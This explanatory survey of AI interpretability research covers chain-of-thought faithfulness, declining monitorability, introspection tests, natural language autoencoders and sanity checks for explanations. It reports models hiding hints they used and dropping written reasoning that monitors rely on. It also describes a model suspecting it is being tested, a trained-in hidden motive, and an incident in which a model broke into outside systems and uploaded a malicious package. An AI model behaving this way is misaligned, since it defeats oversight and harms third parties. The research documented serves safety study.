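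One reader objected to Gao that no person could hold all the detail in a large model in their head, and that hidden structure elsewhere in the model could always undermine an explanation of one part. The reader added that if the aim is only better-supported answers to particular questions, the ambitious approach is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Another reader defended the ambitious approach, arguing that training a model against a simple internal warning signal may teach it to hide the signal. Replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also complained more broadly that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs to be useful within ten years.

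The objection about detail seems right for the largest models, and the loan applicant or the accident investigator needs only part of the explanation. But Gao's point about competing explanations still holds. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 fits every correct answer it gives, and only examining its internal steps revealed the problem. Gao's next goal is a version of GPT-1 that people can fully understand. GPT-1 dates from 2018 and is much smaller than current models.

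## Putting a model's reasoning into words

An attribution graph takes expert work to read, and most people who want to know why a model gave an answer would rather have an explanation in words. That explanation can come from the chain of thought that many models write before they answer, from asking the model what is going on inside it, or from another model trained to translate activations into English. A fluent explanation can be wrong in a way that its reader can't see. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying the 1, but it had used another method.

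### Hints that models use but don't mention

To test whether a chain of thought omits something that influenced the answer, researchers need cases in which they already know what influenced it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic created such cases by asking each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Another was a message offering an answer that somebody had obtained through unauthorised access to the system. The researchers used six kinds of hint, and some of the hints pointed to wrong answers.

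If a model answers C to the plain question and A to the hinted one, the hint probably changed its mind. Chen and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, then calculated

disclosure rate = (switches where the chain of thought admits using the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer),

with a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left the hint out (about 2,100 tokens) than when they mentioned it (about 1,400).

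Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions. In five of the settings, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These rates are alarming, but they come from tests in which deception was unusually easy. A model that has just read "the answer is A" has nothing to work out, so it can use the hint without writing anything about it. For a long calculation, the model may need to write out intermediate steps in its chain of thought. Later in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models hints that took several steps to decode, and the models tended to write out the decoding. These results suggest that a chain of thought is a poor guide to what influenced an easy choice, but a better guide to how a model solved a problem that it couldn't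 solve without writing out the steps.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose authors included Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers could watch models' written reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can identify things such as whether a model's actions will cause harm. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can skip most of the steps and still be useful to a monitor if it reveals a plan to cheat.

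But if a model relies less on written reasoning, there is less for a monitor to check, and that seems to have happened in 2026. Early in the year, OpenAI still considered models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September it released GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the company's own documentation described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, which suggests that shorter chains of thought don't fully explain the decrease.

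Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI told reporters Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that nobody had intended this. The Information had reported that a new technique for improving the model's performance might be responsible, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI also says its findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade the monitor. It has seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside innocent text, and in its alignment tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. These results offer some reassurance about how Astra behaves now, but less about how well the monitor works when a model is trying to evade it, which is when developers need it most.

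In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they control what their chain of thought contains. A model that can solve a problem without writing has less need to reveal its reasoning, and one that can control its chain of thought can keep a topic out of it. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers say both measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but most of these causes are things developers do to make models more capable. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

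Anthropic has seen the same trend in Claude Mythos 5.2, and so have outside testers. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) presented results from the tests that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs on models before their release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), explains that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

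The 2025 position paper, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the European Union's code of practice turns this request into a report that developers file with the EU's AI Office. Such a report can record the decline in monitorability, but finding out what a model was thinking when it wrote nothing requires another source.

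### Asking a model about its own state

One option is to ask the model. But a language model is trained on many human descriptions of thinking, so it can produce another one whether or not it has any access to its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025), Jack Lindsey addressed this problem by adding a pattern to a model's activations and asking the model whether it could detect it.

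Lindsey first needed a direction for a concept such as bread. The recipe was to ask the model to tell about bread, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average for the same request about other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words).

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. While the model read and answered, Lindsey added a multiple of v to its activations. This is ordinary steering with the new requirement that the model report on it.

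Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in Lindsey's study, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings, which were a moderate strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Injections that were too weak went undetected, and those that were too strong made the model ramble about the concept or produce nonsense. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

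A model that was guessing would almost never name the right word, so a success rate of one in five is well above chance. In the successful trials, the model reported an unusual thought before it had written anything about bread, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Lindsey also checked whether the injection merely made the model more inclined to say yes, and found that it didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

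In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually apologised and called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the direction for "bread" into the activations at earlier words, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for choosing it. That reason was made up, since Lindsey had inserted the word. The model seems to have used its earlier internal state to decide whether it had intended the word.

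The model's ability to detect an injected concept is therefore weak evidence that it can explain an ordinary decision. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the J-lens, concluded in July 2026 that Claude has a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, and a much larger volume of automatic processing underneath. That would fit Haiku's mistake about addition, if the lookup of last digits belongs to the automatic part. On this view, a model would struggle to describe such steps, as people struggle to describe how they keep their balance.

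### Activation oracles

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's self-reports by training a separate model to read its activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues call this separate model an activation oracle. It takes an activation and a question in plain English, and writes an answer. The question might be what language a text is in, or whether the model is treating its input as a possible test.

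To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they know. One data set uses conversations in which an instruction told the assistant how to behave, for example to talk about logical paradoxes in quantum mechanics. The researchers take activations from the conversation, ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user, and train it to mention the paradoxes. But nobody knows the right answers to the most interesting questions, such as what a model was planning when it cheated, so the oracle has to generalise to these from questions with known answers.

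A question can also suggest its own answer. If an oracle says yes when asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the answer may come from the activation or from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained some oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question could move their scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked to explain a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated story about making a brand name memorable.

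### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a translator that needs neither questions nor known answers. Their natural language autoencoder does the same job as a sparse autoencoder, but produces English instead of a list of features.

It has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's vector with the activation, h. The verbalizer then writes an explanation, z, of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only this text. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer from which h came, with an extra linear step at the end that turns its final activation into a guess at h. Training tries to make the guess as close as possible:

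L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R is the reconstructor and the average covers many activations and the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers scale every activation to a length of 1 first.

They report success as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7.

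Starting this training from plain copies of the model doesn't work. The model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word, so the verbalizer produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would have to represent at that point to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

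Claude wrote those summaries from the text alone, without seeing any activations, so up to this point the verbalizer has learned only to guess what a reader of the text might have in mind. The next stage drops the summaries. The reconstructor can improve by ordinary gradient descent, since its output is a list of numbers. The verbalizer's output consists of separate words, which can't change by tiny amounts, so the researchers use reinforcement learning, with the reward

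r = −‖h − R(z)‖².

In the experiments on open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose four explanations lead to squared errors of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. The average is 0.25, so training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable English.

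By the end of training, the variance explained was between 0.6 and 0.8. The explanations also became more informative during training, as measured by several tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from the context. Some of the gains were small, though, and accuracy on one classification test rose only from 83% to 86%.

The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Once trained, the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so investigators can't run it on every word of a long transcript.

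### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

An explanation might describe something in the activation that has no effect on what the model does. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the carrot couplet, in which Haiku had activated "rabbit" before starting the second line. They gave the first line to Claude Opus 4.6, took the activation at the line break, and got an explanation that repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

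They then edited the explanation by hand. Every "rabbit" became "mouse", every "habit" became "house", and the carrots became cheese. The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text).

Subtracting should cancel most of the errors that the two reconstructions share, leaving a direction that points from rabbit to mouse. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break, at a strength α:

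h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version likened the man's hunger to that of "a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat", which suggests that the edit disrupted the plan without fully replacing it. When the researchers swapped in the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, the edit had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same swap reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku, where earlier work had established which layer holds the plan, so the failures on Opus may come from reading the wrong layer.

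A simpler interpretation of the result is that a vector built from text full of mice makes a model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with another experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't name any number. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't recur when the researchers tried it through Anthropic's public service.

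### Why Claude answered in Russian

The method is appealing mainly because it can suggest an explanation nobody had thought of. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt containing the word "vodka". The method's explanations referred to Russian before the model reached that word, which suggested that "vodka" was not the cause, though it was the obvious candidate. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

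The researchers looked at five such conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote any of it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to keep treating the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated some prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

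The discovery in the training data makes the explanation convincing. Separate evidence also supports the explanations in another case, in which Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The natural language explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, and they saw no sign of a plan to deceive.

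### Confabulations and how to read past them

Many of the explanations contain specific claims that are false. One explanation of the carrot couplet included a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, which wasn't in the prompt. Such confabulations are easy to catch when they concern the text, because anyone can read it, but readers have no similar way to check whether a model was "weighing its options".

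Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore studied the claims they could check. They ran the method for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract each factual claim and compare it with the source. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. This is disappointing, because one might have expected better reconstruction to eliminate them.

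The explanations' claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than their claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records wrongly said that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of Korean royal annals. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring words.

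The researchers read accordingly, looking for themes and giving little weight to details. They trust a specific claim more if it appears at several positions in the text, and they check whatever they can against the source. Before relying on a conclusion, they look for support from a different method, as they did with the training data and the attribution graph. These habits are sensible, but they are based on how claims about the text go wrong. It is unknown whether claims about a model's thinking go wrong at the same rate or in the same way.

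In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) call confabulation a significant shortcoming of the method, although they helped release it. They run a public version for two open models on Neuronpedia and have asked other researchers for reliable benchmarks that are hard to game.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth

An explanation can be false and still let the reconstructor recover the activation. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an activation has three components, for Korean history, the style of a formal chronicle and a particular king, with values (0.8, 0.6, 0). The text never mentions the king.

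| Explanation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "Korean history" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 |
| "A formal chronicle of Korean history that names King Jungjong" | (0.76, 0.57, 0.31) | 0.10 |

The first explanation is true and the second contains a falsehood, but the second receives a much higher reward because it gets the style right. Leaving out the king would raise the reward further, but the gain would be small, and training could reinforce the omission only if the verbalizer happened to produce it. A false name can even help the reconstruction if it conveys the period or genre. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. These differences held only on average, so the effect of deleting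 a single claim is weak evidence of whether it is true.

The two parts could also develop a private code. The loss doesn't require the reconstructor to interpret words as a person would, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

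A harder problem is that the verbalizer is itself a capable language model. If an activation contains clues that a user is Russian, the verbalizer could infer this even if the model under study never did. The explanation would then describe the verbalizer's own inference, and it might still help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that simpler methods have an advantage here, since a linear probe can do little reasoning of its own. Some information may also be impossible to put into words, and it could be part of the missing 20% to 40% of the variance.

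### Suspicions that a model keeps to itself

Developers test whether a model behaves dangerously by putting it in invented situations, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer. In one run, its written reasoning showed no suspicion, but the explanations of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

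Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the explanations showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They did in 16% of runs of a test about destructive coding, though the model never wrote this down. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

Nobody knows what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure of suspicion changed when it should. They rewrote eleven tests to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from somebody in a laboratory. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the falls were small enough to be due to chance. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test also moved the measure in the expected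 direction. The percentages themselves mean little, because the researchers counted a run as suspicious if any of 50 randomly chosen words had an explanation that expressed suspicion. On the blackmail test, this procedure found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, because the random words mostly missed the place where the model expressed it.

Anthropic also had an AI investigator look for a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a version of Haiku. The model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, all of which came from a hidden aim to get high scores from the program that graded its answers. Without access to the training data, the investigator found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read natural language explanations, and in less than 3% with other tools. When the explanations came from a later layer of the model, they mentioned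 particular habits but not the motive behind them.

### What the translators added to an investigation

A real investigation better shows how useful this evidence is. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

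The model's chain of thought kept describing the internet as a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded that the model believed this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims from the model's statements alone.

Most of the evidence for the change came from behavioural experiments. Investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. The investigators also replayed the moment when the model committed to the upload. When they added signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as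 often. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

These results show biased reasoning, but they don't show whether the model privately doubted what it wrote. The investigators used natural language explanations to look for such doubts. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model had called its surroundings simulated, the explanations contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested it. At one point, the model wrote about filling in a simulated payment page, while the explanation described a real one.

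A second tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. Anthropic regards all this evidence as weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own.

That caution is right, because a verbalizer that recovered the details of the payment page from the activation could have inferred on its own that the page was real, as the fresh copies of Mythos 5 usually did. It would help to know how often the same signal appears as a false alarm in exercises that really are simulated.

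The investigators also asked the model at many points in the transcript whether it might be harming anyone. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied any harm (about 4%), the explanations consistently described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out an innocent reading, that the model was writing an argument for continuing and the explanations merely described that text.

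The investigators also compared two groups of answers from another model involved in the incidents, an unreleased research model. They found the same signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. They found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. Ten cases are few, but if the translator reported rationalisation indiscriminately, it should have done so in both groups.

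The misleading chain of thought affected Anthropic's new monitors as well as the July report. In tests, these monitors, which read models' reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was involved. The investigators still trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than activation tools because researchers have far more experience interpreting such text.

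## Testing whether an explanation is true

To find out whether a particular explanation is true, researchers need tests that it would fail if it were false. Experience with that kind of explanation helps people interpret it but can't replace these tests. Researchers can run the same method on a network that has learned nothing, change the part that the explanation names, use the explanation to predict new behaviour, or check whether small changes to the input make it fail.

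### A network with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

A network with random weights can serve as a control. It has learned nothing, so if a method produces a convincing account of its reasoning, that account can't reflect anything the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scrambled the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards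 negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network.

Some methods were harder to judge by eye. Two of them multiply the gradient by the picture, so a map of a bird kept the bird's shape after the researchers had scrambled several layers. But the signs of the values no longer matched the original, so a pixel that had counted towards "bird" might now count against it. Someone looking only at brightness could easily have missed this.

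Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. If an explanation shows how a network connects pictures with their true labels, it should look very different for a network trained on shuffled ones, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

A method can fail this check because of the pictures used. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version of the check with several objects in each picture, in which one network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random network.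 Its failure in 2018 is therefore weaker evidence against it than it first seemed.

### How much did training add?

Researchers have since obtained plausible explanations of random networks from probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues collected these cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and proposed a standard test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculates

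p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none of 20 copies match it, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies can be enough to meet the usual 5% threshold.

They tried the test on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but the results were not reliably better at any layer than those from 100 random copies. Random copies can do this well because words such as "awful" reveal a reviewer's opinion, and random layers preserve enough information about the words for a probe to detect that opinion. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

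A third experiment used a small model called Pythia, with random copies that kept the trained word vectors. A probe for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation from the word vectors alone, and about 38% from the output of the random layers. The probe did slightly better on the trained layers than on the word vectors and, by the end, clearly better than on the random layers. The model's layers had therefore learned something about geography, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

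Méloux and colleagues call this test a low bar. Passing it shows that training made a difference to the score, but the explanation could still be wrong about what that difference is.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to treat every explanation as an estimate from limited data, much as a pollster treats a survey. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. The error of an explanation e is then

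L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are.

One way to test the claim that a network recognises dogs by their ears and snouts is to use it to predict what label the network will give when the ears are covered. If the predictions are correct for 18 of 20 altered photographs, the estimated error is 10%, but with so few photographs, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Researchers often report only the single figure. Méloux and colleagues recommend also reporting the interval and checking whether the explanation changes when the analysis is repeated with other data or settings.

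The proposal can't stop anyone from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation, but it would make the choice visible. Méloux and colleagues don't intend the proposal for exploratory work, which aims to generate ideas. That exemption matters for tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test.

### Changing the part that the explanation names

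If a causal explanation is true, changing the cause should change the output as the explanation predicts. When researchers replaced the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with California features, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Few false explanations would have predicted that answer. A change that only makes the output worse is much weaker evidence, because almost any large disturbance does that.

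The usual control is a random change of the same size, but it is fairly easy to beat. In a layer with n units, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with any given direction, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for 4,096 units. Suppose the output depends on one direction, and the researcher's candidate has a cosine of 0.16 with it. A small step along the candidate will have about ten times the effect of a typical random step, even though the candidate is about 81 degrees away from the direction that matters. Directions taken from other real features make a stricter control.

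Random changes can also have effects that look meaningful. In 2025, Anton Korznikov and colleagues reported that steering chat models in random directions could make them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. A researcher who added a supposed "compliance" feature and saw the same effect, without testing other directions, might well have believed the label.

Wes Gurnee used the equal-size control in 2024 to examine the errors of sparse autoencoders. Gurnee replaced a language model's activations with either the autoencoder's reconstruction or a random vector equally far from the original. The reconstruction disturbed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random vector did. The size of the error therefore couldn't explain the extra disruption, and the autoencoder seemed to be losing information that was particularly important to those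 predictions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built the random control into the autoencoder itself by keeping some of its parts at or near random values and training the rest. One of their tests measures whether a researcher can edit one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. On a test of how interpretable the features were, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90.

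These controls are less random than they sound. In one version, each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting point, which is very high in a layer with thousands of units, so the autoencoder could still learn a lot. The results do show that these tests barely distinguish a freely trained dictionary of features from a severely restricted one.

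Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. They mostly missed the rare features, which could be a serious problem for anyone looking for a behaviour that a model seldom shows.

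Interventions can miss a real cause when a network has a backup. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting only one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who ran only these tests would conclude that neither unit matters, although setting both to 0 would keep the output at 0 whatever the input. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does reveal its influence, because the output changes to 1. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which combinations of interventions to try.

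A test can also support a false explanation. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that changing a network's activations along a chosen direction can produce the predicted effect by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the network. That is a good defence if the goal is control, but it doesn't show why the network gave its original answer.

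### Predicting what the network will do

An explanation should also help whoever has it to predict behaviour they haven't seen. OpenAI's test of neuron descriptions, in which GPT-4 guesses activations from a description, turns this into a number called the simulation score. In its basic form, the score is the correlation between the real activations, a, and the simulated ones, s:

score = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²],

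where ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Here is an invented example with two candidate descriptions of the same neuron:

| Word | Real activation | Guess from "bridges" | Guess from "water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| bridge | 10 | 8 | 3 |
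| opened | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column averages 3. For "bridges", the top of the fraction is 9 − 1 + 35 + 9 = 52 and the bottom is √(68 × 44), or about 54.7, so the score is 0.95. "Water" scores only 0.20, though it also sounds reasonable for a neuron that responds to rivers and bridges.

OpenAI scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, and only a little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher. Even a high score can mislead. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues examined GPT-4's highest-confidence descriptions and found many errors, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. The choice of text also matters, since in 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons in BERT that seemed to represent different concepts in different collections of text.

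A prediction test also can't show whether a network had to learn anything to produce the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They used a score called fuzzing, which takes less compute. A language model reads a feature's description and some passages with certain words marked, then judges whether the marked words activate the feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped.

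The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been correct. Those features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe and predict. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The average score doesn't reflect this difference, so a feature that responds only to the word "bridge" could score as well as one that represents a complex idea.

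### When people use the explanation

People can take the same kind of test, and the results have often been disappointing. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict a model's answers before and after seeing explanations. They compared five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data, and few clearly helped. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped, which is a good reason not to use such ratings as evidence.

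Simple models are easier to predict, but people don't necessarily use them better. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats with help from a model. Those who could see the workings of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following its advice when they should have. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded them.

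A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues is one of the clearest cases of explanations raising trust without raising accuracy. People worked on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

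Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A person working with it corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes but also changes 10 of its right answers to wrong ones, and so finishes with 80 right. The system then adds persuasive explanations, and the person accepts every answer. They still get 80 right, but they now agree with the system 100 times instead of 80 and no longer catch any of its errors. An experiment therefore has to report separately people's accuracy on the questions the system gets wrong.

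Language models' explanations of their own answers can have the same problem. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether people could use such explanations to infer how the model would answer related questions. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The models' answers often didn't match what their explanations implied, and more plausible explanations didn't match the answers any more often.

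These studies used older models and mostly short explanations of single answers, so their results may not apply to an expert who spends a week with an attribution graph. But Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, so a diagram with 236 nodes could be accurate and still not let its reader predict anything.

### Attacking the explanation

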